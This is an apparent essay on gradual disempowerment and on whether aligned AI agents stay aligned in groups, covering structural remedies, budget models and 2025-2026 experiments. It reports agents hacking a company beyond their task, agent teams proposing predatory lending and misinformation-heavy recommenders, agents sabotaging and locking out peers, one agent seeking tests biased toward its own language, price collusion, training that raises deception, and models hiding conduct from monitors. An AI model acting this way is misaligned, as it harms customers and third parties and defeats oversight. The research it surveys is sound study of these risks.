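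If AI does the work better and more cheaply, an institution loses little when people refuse to do it. Suppose a government gets four-fifths of its revenue from taxes on wages and one-fifth from AI companies. A long general strike would nearly bankrupt it. If the proportions were reversed, the same strike would cost it a fifth of its revenue, while a law that drove the companies abroad would cost it four-fifths. Citizens could still vote, but ministers would have a strong reason to side with the companies.

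Aligning individual AI systems does not restore the balance, because an aligned AI obeys its principal, usually a company or a government. An official who dislikes an order may delay it, leak it or resign, but an aligned system carries it out. 80,000 Hours mentions this ruthlessness as one reason AI may be given such jobs.

Losing influence in one area then makes it harder for people to keep it in the others. Powerful companies have long influenced governments, and media companies that use AI to make addictive material could change what voters want. None of this requires anyone to make an obvious mistake. 80,000 Hours describes boards whose share price collapses after they overrule their AI advisers, because the advisers' strategy was much better. Officials who want to change a public service find that they do not understand the systems running it. By the time the systems' targets visibly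 diverge from what is good for people, people may no longer be able to change them. In the extreme case, humanity dies out. Tom Davidson doubts this last stage because he expects people to keep enough wealth to respond.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress, as if society had no effect on it. Strikes, bans and public distrust could keep AI out of work that institutions now need people to do. But the argument does not depend on how quickly AI replaces people, so resistance solves the problem only if it lasts.

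Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the paper, said in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025) that some readers had mistaken the paper for an argument about competition alone. Some drugs make people self-destructive without giving anybody a competitive advantage, and new technology could do the same. Reducing the problem to competition may also lead readers to think that ending competition would solve it. A world government might stop rivalry between states, but its own factions would still build coalitions, flatter leaders and buy votes.

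Researchers have begun to look for signs of disempowerment in ordinary use of AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines cases in which AI leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own. Merely taking an AI's advice does not count. The study connects these cases to the larger argument that teams of people and AI whose work is more efficient but reflects human values less well may drive out people who work alone. Its evidence is about individual users, so it does not show how much companies and states still need people, which the larger argument depends on.

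### Remedies without a plan

Kulveit and colleagues propose that researchers measure how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and politics, and plan how to recognize warning signs. They suggest that governments could require human oversight and tax income from AI progressively. To help people keep control, they also propose stronger democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent individual citizens. Their most ambitious proposal is research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep a whole society of people and machines in line with human values.

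*Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process it describes. Most of these remedies need help from the same institutions that the paper expects to drift away from human interests. Douglas warns that governments may have their own incentives to reduce human influence, so they can't be relied on to use any measure of it well. A government could also meet a target for human decision-making only on paper.

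Douglas considers red tape crucial in the short term but "basically doomed" in the long term, probably because a country that makes people review every decision loses speed, and loses more as AI gets faster. Norway, which Douglas lists among the cases worth studying, may show what protections can do when they are in place early, though one rich country is weak evidence. Many states that live on oil income have neglected their citizens, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil.

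Delegates might last longer, because they do not slow anyone down. Douglas thinks many of the dynamics behind existential risk would become much weaker if everyone had an aligned AI that could bargain for them at almost no cost. People living downstream of a factory, for example, could quickly agree on a joint offer to its owner. However, a delegate can only trade what its client has, so it cannot make anyone want to deal with a client who owns nothing and whose work nobody needs.

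Douglas also wants companies to build AI that works alongside people, and suggests benchmarks for how well people and AI perform together. One reader replied that the best way to make AI more helpful to people is to make it more capable in general, so the benchmarks would hardly delay full automation. Douglas still thought it valuable to lengthen the period in which people with AI outperform AI alone.

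### Großmann's case against waiting

In the most recent version of this position, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence argues that alignment has no clear definition, that nobody can guarantee it, and that it would not be enough anyway.

The definition causes trouble when people infer misalignment from harm. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. People would have called it aligned. If transformers later did great damage, they could look back and call it misaligned. Großmann wants to judge a system by a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time. But people disagree about the right target, and AI can change it. People who deal with AI every day may come to accept machine decisions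 that they would once have refused.

Großmann's argument about guarantees relies partly on computer science. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. For sufficiently general programs, no method works in every case, however long it runs. Monitoring has gaps too, because a model trained against a monitor may learn to hide what it is doing. These worst-case results count against a general certificate of safety, but they do not show that a particular system will fail. Großmann accepts that developers can solve narrow problems under restricted conditions.

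Critch and Großmann both argue that imperfect alignment is not good enough, because rare failures add up over many uses. Großmann adds that systems able to copy themselves can spread a single failure.

Großmann also gives examples of harm that alignment would not prevent. In predictive policing, software sends officers to a district, they record more crime because they are there, and the software sends still more officers. This can happen even when the officers report crime accurately. In another example, a small group of hackers is about to give up on attacking unfamiliar software. An AI explains the software, interprets logs and adapts code for them. Each answer is acceptable in itself, but together they make the attack possible.

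Großmann concludes that alignment does not carry over from individual agents to the group they form. Researchers could try to align the group itself, but the same problem returns when it interacts with other groups, companies and governments. Großmann cites experiments on groups of agents as support, but concedes that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

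Großmann recommends investing now in limiting harm and making institutions more resilient. Developers would assess effects on society during training and after release. If AI agents started to flood a public office with applications, the developers and the office would deal with it together. Anyone who deploys an agent would remain identifiable and accountable. Großmann still sees value in alignment research, largely because it shows how models fail.

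### Resilience without the catastrophe

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already proposed a resilience program in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread slowly, and expect people to stay in control of it.

They define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm, and divide the policies that build it into four groups:

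- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets.
- Building capacity, for example through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government.
- Preparing defenses, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
- Promoting competition, with open model releases and several regulators instead of one.

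They expect the first three to help whatever AI turns out to be, but admit that the fourth could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

Their reasons differ sharply from Großmann's. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, and they think systemic harms such as inequality and democratic decline are very serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also see no straightforward reason for countries to race to the bottom on safety, since accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. They point out that nuclear weapons led to an arms race but nuclear power did not. They leave military AI out of this comparison, although much of the worry about racing concerns it.

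Someone who accepts the structural premise therefore cannot adopt the whole program. Its fourth group encourages the competition that Andrew Critch and David Krueger see as the source of danger. The other three are easier to accept, but they would do only part of what Kulveit and colleagues want. A resilient system keeps working through a shock, whereas gradual disempowerment may involve no shock. A tax office that survives every cyberattack is resilient even if citizens no longer have a say in how it works. Protecting the press and elections is the part of the program closest to the remedies for gradual disempowerment.

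Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI systems will have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusts them with important ones. This safeguard should keep out unreliable systems, but it may not prevent gradual disempowerment. In that scenario, the systems pass the test, and boards and ministries hand over more because the AI has done so well.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have done little to build resilience because it requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and the American government is bad at all of these. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because the president can do it alone, but they think this buys a few months at most before other developers catch up. If they are right about governments, the weaknesses that cause the neglect of resilience also make it hard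 to achieve, so a donor should not treat the neglect as proof that more funding would accomplish much.

### Why alignment still matters

Most structural remedies assume that AI agents do as they are told. Großmann cites an incident, investigated by the risk assessors at METR, in which OpenAI's agents did not and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but one reasoned that the task was impossible and that its "peers" were taking part in the attack too. A rule against the attack would have achieved little, because the agents already knew they were not supposed to do it.

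The same problem affects rules for markets of AI agents. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) want developers to design institutions, such as systems for bidding and reputation, along with the agents that will use them. A reputation system punishes cheats only if others can recognize them. Trivedi and colleagues note that a developer can retrain an AI or deploy it through a shell that hides who is responsible. An agent that evades its own developer could escape punishment this way too.

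An agent aligned with its principal will break a rule if the principal wants it to, so alignment does not make the agent law-abiding. But alignment does let a government or company keep a rule it has accepted. Without alignment, an agreement among rivals would fail even if they all meant to honor it.

Competition also does the most damage when systems are unreliable. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of a race, only states that have not mastered their technology cause disasters. A company that skips safety reviews to keep up with its competitors loses more when its system is less reliable.

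*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay about the paper, divides the problem into two phases. The first is alignment, and people lose if they fail at it. The second comes after they succeed, when they still have to keep control of systems much more capable than they are.

Alignment is less strictly necessary if society could contain a system that misbehaves. If r is the chance of containing it, the chance of a good outcome in the a × s model becomes s × (a + (1 − a) × r). With a = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the value of each kind of work changes as follows.

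| Chance of containing a misaligned system (r) | Worth of a point of alignment | Worth of a point of structural work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Alignment is strictly necessary only if r is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the main defenses against misaligned AI lie outside the model, in secure infrastructure and existing controls on important decisions, which suggests that r is fairly high. Containment is worth more when alignment is less reliable. At s = 0.5, raising r by one percentage point raises the chance of success by 0.05 points if a = 0.9, but by 0.30 points if a = 0.4. Doubts about alignment like Großmann's therefore strengthen the case for resilience, provided r can be raised.

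If alignment were both strictly necessary and impossible, no amount of resilience would help, and the only safe choice would be not to build powerful AI. Großmann avoids this conclusion by treating alignment as a form of risk control that comes in degrees.

### From a formula to a budget

The claim that alignment is necessary but not sufficient can also be true or false by definition. Alignment is automatically sufficient if an aligned AI is any AI that leads to good outcomes, but it is almost as easily insufficient if an aligned AI is one that obeys its owner, since owners can want terrible things. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one participant called current technical plans necessary but not sufficient. Another replied that gradual disempowerment is exactly the kind of problem where corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, is relevant.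 They may have meant different things by technical success.

Even with an agreed definition, "necessary but not sufficient" gives almost no guidance on how to divide a budget. Suppose a fraction x of a fixed budget goes to alignment, which succeeds with probability x^p, and the rest goes to structural work, which succeeds with probability (1 − x)^q. Here p and q describe how strongly each probability depends on funding. If the chance of a good outcome is the product of the two, it is zero when either gets no funding, so both are necessary and neither is sufficient. The best fraction for alignment is p / (p + q), which can be anything between 0 and 1.

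| p | q | Best share for alignment | Chance alignment fails | Chance structural work fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% | 9% | 15% |

In the last row, structural failure is more likely than alignment failure, consistent with the structural premise, but alignment still deserves four-fifths of the money. If 95 percent of all spending already goes to alignment, though, then with the same p and q another dollar does nearly five times as much good in structural work as in alignment. So someone could believe both that alignment deserves most of the money and that every new donor should fund something else.

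Even if alignment is necessary but not sufficient, deciding how to divide effort between it and other work requires further claims about how much is already being done, how hard the work is and when it has to happen. On neglect, Critch argued that companies would pay for alignment anyway. Douglas lists a counterargument, that humanity will have every incentive to solve gradual disempowerment, so the problem does not deserve effort that could go to other existential risks. 80,000 Hours mentions a related possibility, that advanced AI will help people solve it if they avoid the other dangers. It still recommends that more people study the problem, because the likelihood of these scenarios and the best remedies are so uncertain.

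Großmann also claims that waiting for a solution to alignment may delay measures that people already need. This supports starting now, but Großmann never compares what a dollar would achieve in each field. Trivedi and colleagues add that interaction problems are hardest to solve after deployment, which is when developers who put them off will have to face them. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reported researchers' view that the time to prepare is now.

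The view of Douglas, who co-wrote the original paper, fits this case less well than one might expect. He thinks the hardest part of the problem is understanding how a civilization and its members can stay aligned with each other. His best guess is that people will have to wait for aligned AI systems, close to human level, to solve it. He agrees on that point with those who put alignment first, but he still wants people to try in advance, and he wants indicators and legal barriers in place while people have influence.

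Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the calculation because they think estimates of AI risk have no sound basis and vary too widely to guide policy. They would choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. This rule favors their first three groups of policies, but it doesn't rank them or give a donor a way to compare them with alignment research, which also helps under many assumptions.

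David Krueger, who also co-wrote the paper, draws a much more drastic conclusion. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. He thinks other measures may reduce the risk but not to an acceptable level, and that resilience is pointless if humanity goes extinct. His claim about how much risk is acceptable does not depend on which kind of work reduces risk most efficiently. A ban would gain time for work on both alignment and institutions, but governments would have to agree on it and be able to detect violations.

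## Whether aligned systems stay aligned in groups

People who prioritize aligning individual AI systems generally expect systems that behave well alone to behave at least tolerably together. Critics such as Großmann expect that they often will not. Several teams have recently tested this by giving the same job to a single AI agent and to a group of them.

### A million chances to fail

In the 2021 discussion under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch objected that Paul Christiano spoke of systems as either aligned or not, although research only makes them more aligned by degrees. Treating a mostly aligned system as fully aligned is dangerous because, as Critch had calculated the year before, a system that is 99.99 percent reliable will almost certainly fail at least once in a million uses.

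He allowed that systems close enough to perfect alignment might keep correcting themselves until they reach it, and "aligned" could then mean close enough to do so. He doubted that the margin was wide, or that anyone could define it without considering what other people affected by the system would accept.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which may well be false for copies of one model. It also assumes that one failure is enough to cause a disaster, but many disasters would take more than one. The table below keeps the failure rate at 0.01 percent and changes only how the failures cluster.

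| A million decisions | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of at least 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fails independently | 100 | practically 100% | practically 0 |
| Groups of 1,000 fail together | 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| All fail together or not at all | 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

If one failure is enough to cause a disaster, independent failures are the most dangerous. But if a disaster takes a thousand failures at about the same time, as a crash across many companies might, independent failures would almost never cause one. The greatest danger then comes from failures that cluster in groups of about a thousand.

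The calculation also treats 99.99 percent as fixed, though an agent's reliability may change once it works with others. Colleagues could lead it into mistakes it would not make alone, or they could catch its mistakes. If a reviewer stopped 99 percent of the failures, the chance that all million decisions go well would rise from practically zero to 37 percent. If the reviewer shared the agent's blind spots and missed half of the failures, the chance would still be practically zero.

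### Teams that share a goal

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It tests single agents and "AI organizations" on 12 tasks. An AI organization is a team whose members have different roles, talk to each other and work toward a common goal. The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 for both, so each team consisted of copies of the model that the single agent used.

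In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy. A client asked for a plan to raise profits or cut costs, and each request invited conduct that a US federal agency had punished in a real company, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. The team's managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion, so that role-playing alone would not explain any difference between it and the team.

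A separate AI model then scored each proposal from 0 to 1 on business value and on ethics. The ethics score measured how well the proposal followed principles adapted from Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

In one task, a bank wanted 25 percent more profit from consumer loans. The bank said its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who refinanced their loans or paid late fees. A single agent refused to target them and instead suggested programs to improve customers' financial health. Shen and colleagues report in a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog that the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while a team of agents scored 0.8 and 0.35. One team proposed targeting zip codes with household incomes below $45,000 and designing loans to be refinanced every 18 months.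 When some of its agents raised ethical concerns, the team added a plan for documents to show regulators.

Part of the gap exists because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues removed all the refusals, about 78 percent of the gap remained. They also asked crowdworkers, who were not specialists in ethics or law, to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them. The crowdworkers gave single agents an average of 0.72 on ethics and teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI grader. So the AI grader exaggerated the gap somewhat, but the human raters also scored single agents well above teams.

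For the other two tasks, the researchers could run the software the agents wrote, so they needed no grader. One task was to write a system for recommending news articles, where false stories tended to attract more views. The teams' systems got more views than the single agents' but also recommended more misinformation. The other was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home. The teams' programs saved more money than the single agents' but missed more cases.

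Shen and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that dividing up the work caused much of the harm. A manager split the job into pieces, and constraints that nobody wrote into a piece tended to be dropped. Consultants with a broad role raised ethical concerns, but those who only searched the web or projected revenue did not. Some agents ignored colleagues' objections and then stopped emailing those who had objected. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation, although it had written a more balanced method itself. Adding reviews alone did not close the gap.

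Whether the team was less aligned depends on whose wishes count. The team gave the bank the plan for profit it asked for, but broke the developer's rules, which also protect people outside the conversation. If aligning a single system means making it do what the user wants, the agents were obedient and the result was still harmful, as the structural premise predicts. Judged by the developer's intentions, though, each agent has a fault, because it keeps the rules when it knows the whole problem but breaks them when it knows only a part. Better training might remove that fault.

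### What a better model changed

Shen and colleagues tested that possibility by repeating the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose safety as an agent Anthropic had tested more closely. They used a regression to separate any general increase in the newer model's caution from any specific reduction in the difference between one agent and a team.

| Task | Team's ethics score minus single agent's, Opus 4.1 | The same, Opus 4.5 | Change in the team's business score with Opus 4.5 |
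|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (10 scenarios) | −0.48 | −0.05 | −0.58 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| News recommendation | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams nearly closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, both behaved better, but the gap stayed the same. The number of single agents that combined an AI predictor with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, rose from 30 of 50 to 42. The number of teams that relied on the AI predictor alone barely changed, from 37 of 50 to 36. Even in the consultancy tasks, a few Opus 4.5 teams wrote proposals with very low ethics scores for a car plant and an election campaign.

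The last column measures a kind of alignment tax. A consultancy that replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 would have gained about 0.50 on ethics and lost about 0.58 on business, and a less careful rival could have kept the old team and won the consultancy's clients. The business score excludes fines, so the tax is smaller if clients expect punishment. Countrywide Financial, whose conduct inspired the lending task, paid $335 million. A better model can keep a team aligned while the team's owner still has a reason not to use it. The experiment therefore supports both alignment work and structural work.

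Models from OpenAI showed no consistent gap between single agents and teams, but this doesn't mean their teams were safe. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team. GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format, so its teams did worse at business. A gap can appear only if the single agent behaves ethically and the team works well enough to behave less ethically.

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and others with none, and found that team size and hierarchy had small effects. The ethics score rose with the share of ordinary agents and fell with the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics. Adding even a few agents with those instructions to an ordinary team lowered its ethics score without a matching gain in business performance.

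Opus 4.5 differs from Opus 4.1 in ability as well as alignment, so its better results could come from either. The comparison using the 90 consultancies changed only the instructions and kept the same underlying model, so it shows more clearly that the members' conduct affects the group's, though an instruction to ignore ethics is only a rough substitute for poor alignment.

### Agents with conflicting instructions

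Members of a consultancy share a goal, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had different goals. Researchers asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents had four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for each model.

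With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, the newest model in the comparison, 98 percent of the episodes ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents undid their sabotage, apologized, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and admitted that it had not.

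The figure for Mythos 5 makes its conduct look gentler than it was, because in some episodes one agent had already won by force before it gave up its advantage. Anthropic notes that its strongest models could lock out rivals faster and often did so before making peace. That is tolerable in a shared programming project, where the winner can restore the others' access, but it would not be in Critch's story of two countries with automatic retaliation, where the first forceful move cannot be taken back.

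Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest over which programming language ran fastest. One agent looked for tests that would appear neutral but favor its own language. The losing agents gave way gracefully, abandoning what their users had asked for. A company whose agent conceded a market to a rival's agent in this way would probably tell its next agent not to concede, even though people may be glad that AI agents can resolve disputes like this.

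In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers made three to eight agents ordinary competitors in a simulated market. Each bought goods at the same wholesale price and tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed the private channel, the agents watched each other's public prices and matched them to the penny.

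Each seller served its own principal well, but customers would have paid higher prices. This harm is structural in Shah and colleagues' strict sense, because correcting one seller would not restore competition while the others kept matching prices. The result also lends some support to Critch's reply to Christiano that highly automated companies would strike deals quickly. The sellers in this market did so because each profited immediately from cooperating, although the experiment gave no one the job of protecting customers.

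However, these models did not always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all betrayed each other at the same time even though they could communicate, and their total reward collapsed.

The agents did worst when they had no way to communicate. The researchers asked them to run jobs on a system with limited capacity. Each agent sent requests repeatedly to get its own jobs through, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, about one in 20,000. Sending many requests makes sense for one agent, but when all of them do it, few jobs get through. A shared forum where the agents could agree on a rule might prevent this, but Anthropic expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

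### When agreement proves little

The queue flooded partly because the agents behaved alike. When a system is crowded, some people wait, some give up and some complain, but copies of one model tend to react the same way. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose exactly the same name for a piece of work, although they could have called it anything. When agents had to write a short story on any subject, several chose the same title.

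Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organization Gradient Institute, describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, which companies are most likely to trust with important work.

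These findings count against the assumption of independence in Critch's calculation. Correlated failures make a long run without any failure more likely, but they also make it more likely that many systems fail at once and that the reviewers fail with them. Gradient Institute warns that people monitoring such a group will see several agents confidently agree on a wrong answer, just as they would on a right one.

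Agents can also agree too readily because they defer to each other. Anthropic's researchers gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, and these combined favored the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 episodes, while groups of the other models did so in 17 to 36 percent, which is worse than chance. A single agent that knew all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' errors came from the discussion rather than from the agents' ability to judge.

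One reason may be that an agent trained to be helpful does not press an objection against everyone else. Shen and colleagues saw similar behavior in agents with ethical doubts, which added a warning to another agent's proposal instead of rejecting it. Making agents more stubborn would not fully solve this, because an agent also has to know when to doubt its sources. Anthropic also tested this by having one agent make decisions from the reports of four others, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

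Großmann cites three studies from 2026 that suggest the same conclusion. De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion, and found that pressure to conform could move a whole population of agents to the opposite opinion. Bajaj and colleagues changed only the order in which agents spoke, and the group's decisions changed substantially. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and a private channel. Some agents began to pursue conflicting goals, and the group did worse, though agents that discussed colluding did not always go through with it.

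A group can become much less reliable when its members follow whoever speaks first. Suppose 101 agents vote on whether to stop a dangerous project, and each on its own has a 60 percent chance of voting to stop. If they vote independently, the majority stops it about 98 percent of the time. If they all follow the first to speak, the group stops it only 60 percent of the time, no more often than a single agent would. The result was worse in the study by De Marzo and colleagues, where the group ended up against the view its members had started with.

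These studies use weak notions of alignment, such as an agent's default opinion. That opinion may be wrong, so a group that abandons it may have improved. The findings still matter to anyone who hopes that many decent agents will monitor each other, because that requires at least some agents to hold out against the rest.

### Training on what wins

In the experiments so far, the situation changed but the models did not. Competition can also change the models, because companies train them on whatever succeeds. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. "Moloch" is a popular name for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

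The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each subject, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by another AI chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. El and Zou instructed the model to stay truthful throughout.

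Training on the audience's reasons usually made the messages win more often and also changed the share of messages with each fault.

| Fault | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Campaign message contains disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Campaign message uses populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
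| Social media post encourages harmful behavior | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Social media post contains disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The headline figure of 188.6 percent more disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, while Llama's posts became more accurate. El and Zou's abstract also pairs some figures from different models. It sets Llama's 4.9 percent gain in vote share beside Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation. Llama's own disinformation rose by more, 26.2 percent, so the mistake does not weaken their case.

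Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented the products 40 percent more often after this training but won only about half a percentage point more of their contests. Companies that cannot tell which part of a message persuades people may train models to be dishonest without benefiting from it. Llama's pitches did become more persuasive, and real people chose the trained model's version in 520 of the 925 comparisons that El and Zou ran.

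The experiment tests a small-scale version of the pressure in Critch's Production Web, but no competitor changed its messages in response to another's, and the audience never learned it had been misled. The models are also far weaker than current ones. El and Zou show that training a well-behaved model on what sells can make it behave worse. They do not show whether the model's owner could prevent this cheaply, for example by discarding false messages before training.

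### Two ways to read the evidence

Those who doubt that alignment carries over to groups can point out that all these problems appeared in safety-trained models. Shen and colleagues conclude that testing single agents does not certify a team, and this is hard to dispute. Opus 4.1 refused to help with predatory lending when it worked alone, so a developer who tested it only that way would have approved it. A model that passed the consultancy tasks both alone and in a team could still have failed on the news task.

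Those who put alignment first can point to the trend. The later model had a much smaller gap across 11 of the 12 tasks taken together, Mythos 5 reached a truce almost every time, and the newest models were better at noticing lies and using scattered evidence. If this trend continued, most of the gain from each advance in single-system alignment would carry over to groups. In the a × s model, k would then be positive, since better alignment would also improve how systems deal with each other.

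The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because newer models are more capable as well as better aligned. Choosing the right job candidate from scattered facts depends mainly on ability, and recognizing that a rival has conflicting instructions rather than bad intentions depends partly on it. Greater ability does not always help people outside the group, as when the sellers fixed prices.

A better test would compare models of equal ability but different alignment training, both alone and in groups. Anthropic thinks coordination does not follow automatically from greater intelligence or from better alignment of individuals. Its joint programming tests are consistent with this. Agents built on two older models often wrote conflicting code, while those built on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and finished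 most of their work, though Sonnet 5 was not the most capable of the five models.

The results also depend on what the group is for. A well-aligned agent has some chance of noticing a harm that falls within the group's task, such as a missed case of sepsis. In the simulated market, though, the harm falls on customers outside the group, so it can happen even when every agent does its job faithfully. More obedient agents would not have lowered those prices. To refuse to fix prices, an agent would have had to put the customers or the law above its own principal's profit.

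Developers have a commercial reason to keep teams of agents inside one company aligned, because a customer who buys a team will not want it to break the law on the customer's behalf. They have less reason to study how their agents behave toward a competitor's agents, and hardly any to make their agents collude less. An outside donor who accepts Critch's argument about neglect would therefore learn little from funding tests of teams inside one company, and more from funding tests of how agents treat competitors' agents and whether they collude.

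### Rivals over the long run

None of these experiments tested long-term competition among agents working for rival principals, the situation most relevant to the structural premise. Shen and colleagues studied cooperating agents because companies deploy those more often. Anthropic's quarrelling agents were three copies of one model, and their dispute lasted four hours. The sellers in the simulated market had opposing interests but no owners who could react to the results.

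Those owners are essential to Critch's story of the automated chief executive, whose board loosens its control to keep up with rivals. An experiment could give each agent a human or simulated owner who sees the profits after every round and may then change the instructions, switch to another developer's model or remove the safeguards. Researchers could run it for hundreds of rounds and measure how much control the owners had given up by the end. They could vary how aligned the agents are, how much advantage a careless owner gains and how likely an authority is to catch a breach.

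If owners who used well-aligned agents kept their safeguards and fell only slightly behind their competitors, that would support Christiano's expectation that alignment removes most of the competitive disadvantage of keeping human values. If they dropped their safeguards one after another even though every agent followed its instructions, the case for agreements among competitors would be stronger. Simulated owners would be an imperfect substitute for real ones, because an AI playing a worried board may be more or less patient than a real board.

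Experiments like Anthropic's also give agents more freedom to be generous than they would have in a market. When an agent concedes in a programming contest, its disappointed user can't choose a more ruthless agent for the next one. Users in a market can, so the agents still in use after several years may not be the ones that reached a truce.

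## Whether competitors would cooperate once warned

Giving every AI company and government a system that told it the truth about the danger of racing would stop most of them if they race because they misjudge that danger. Work on single-system alignment would then solve much of the structural problem. But if each gains by racing whatever the others do, they would carry on despite the warning. Carl Shulman's argument about honest AI advisers depends on leaders being willing to stop once warned.

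### When holding back pays

Game theorists often describe a race as a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two rivals each choose to race or to hold back, and there are four possible payoffs:

- T, for racing while the other holds back.
- R, for each rival when both hold back.
- P, for each rival when both race.
- S, for holding back while the other races.

In a prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers, each does best by racing while the other cooperates, second best if both cooperate, third best if both race, and worst by cooperating while the other races. In a single round, racing therefore gives each developer a better outcome whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual racing.

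Repetition gives them something to lose. Suppose both hold back until one of them races, and after that both race forever. Let δ be the weight on the future, meaning how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. A rival who keeps holding back gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A rival who races gets T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

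δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5. If winning the race once is worth 20 instead of 5, the threshold rises to about 0.89.

The weight a company puts on the future includes the chance that there will be a next round. A perfectly patient company that sees a one-in-five chance each round of somebody winning for good has a weight of 0.8. It would hold back if the prize were 5 and race if the prize were 20.

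The condition assumes that the loser can still punish the winner. A company or country with a decisive lead in AI might not have to fear punishment. If the winner gets R or more in every later round, holding back isn't worthwhile at any weight on the future below 1.

It also assumes that rivals notice cheating immediately. If a cheater collects T for m rounds before its rival reacts, the condition becomes δ^m ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is much harder to meet.

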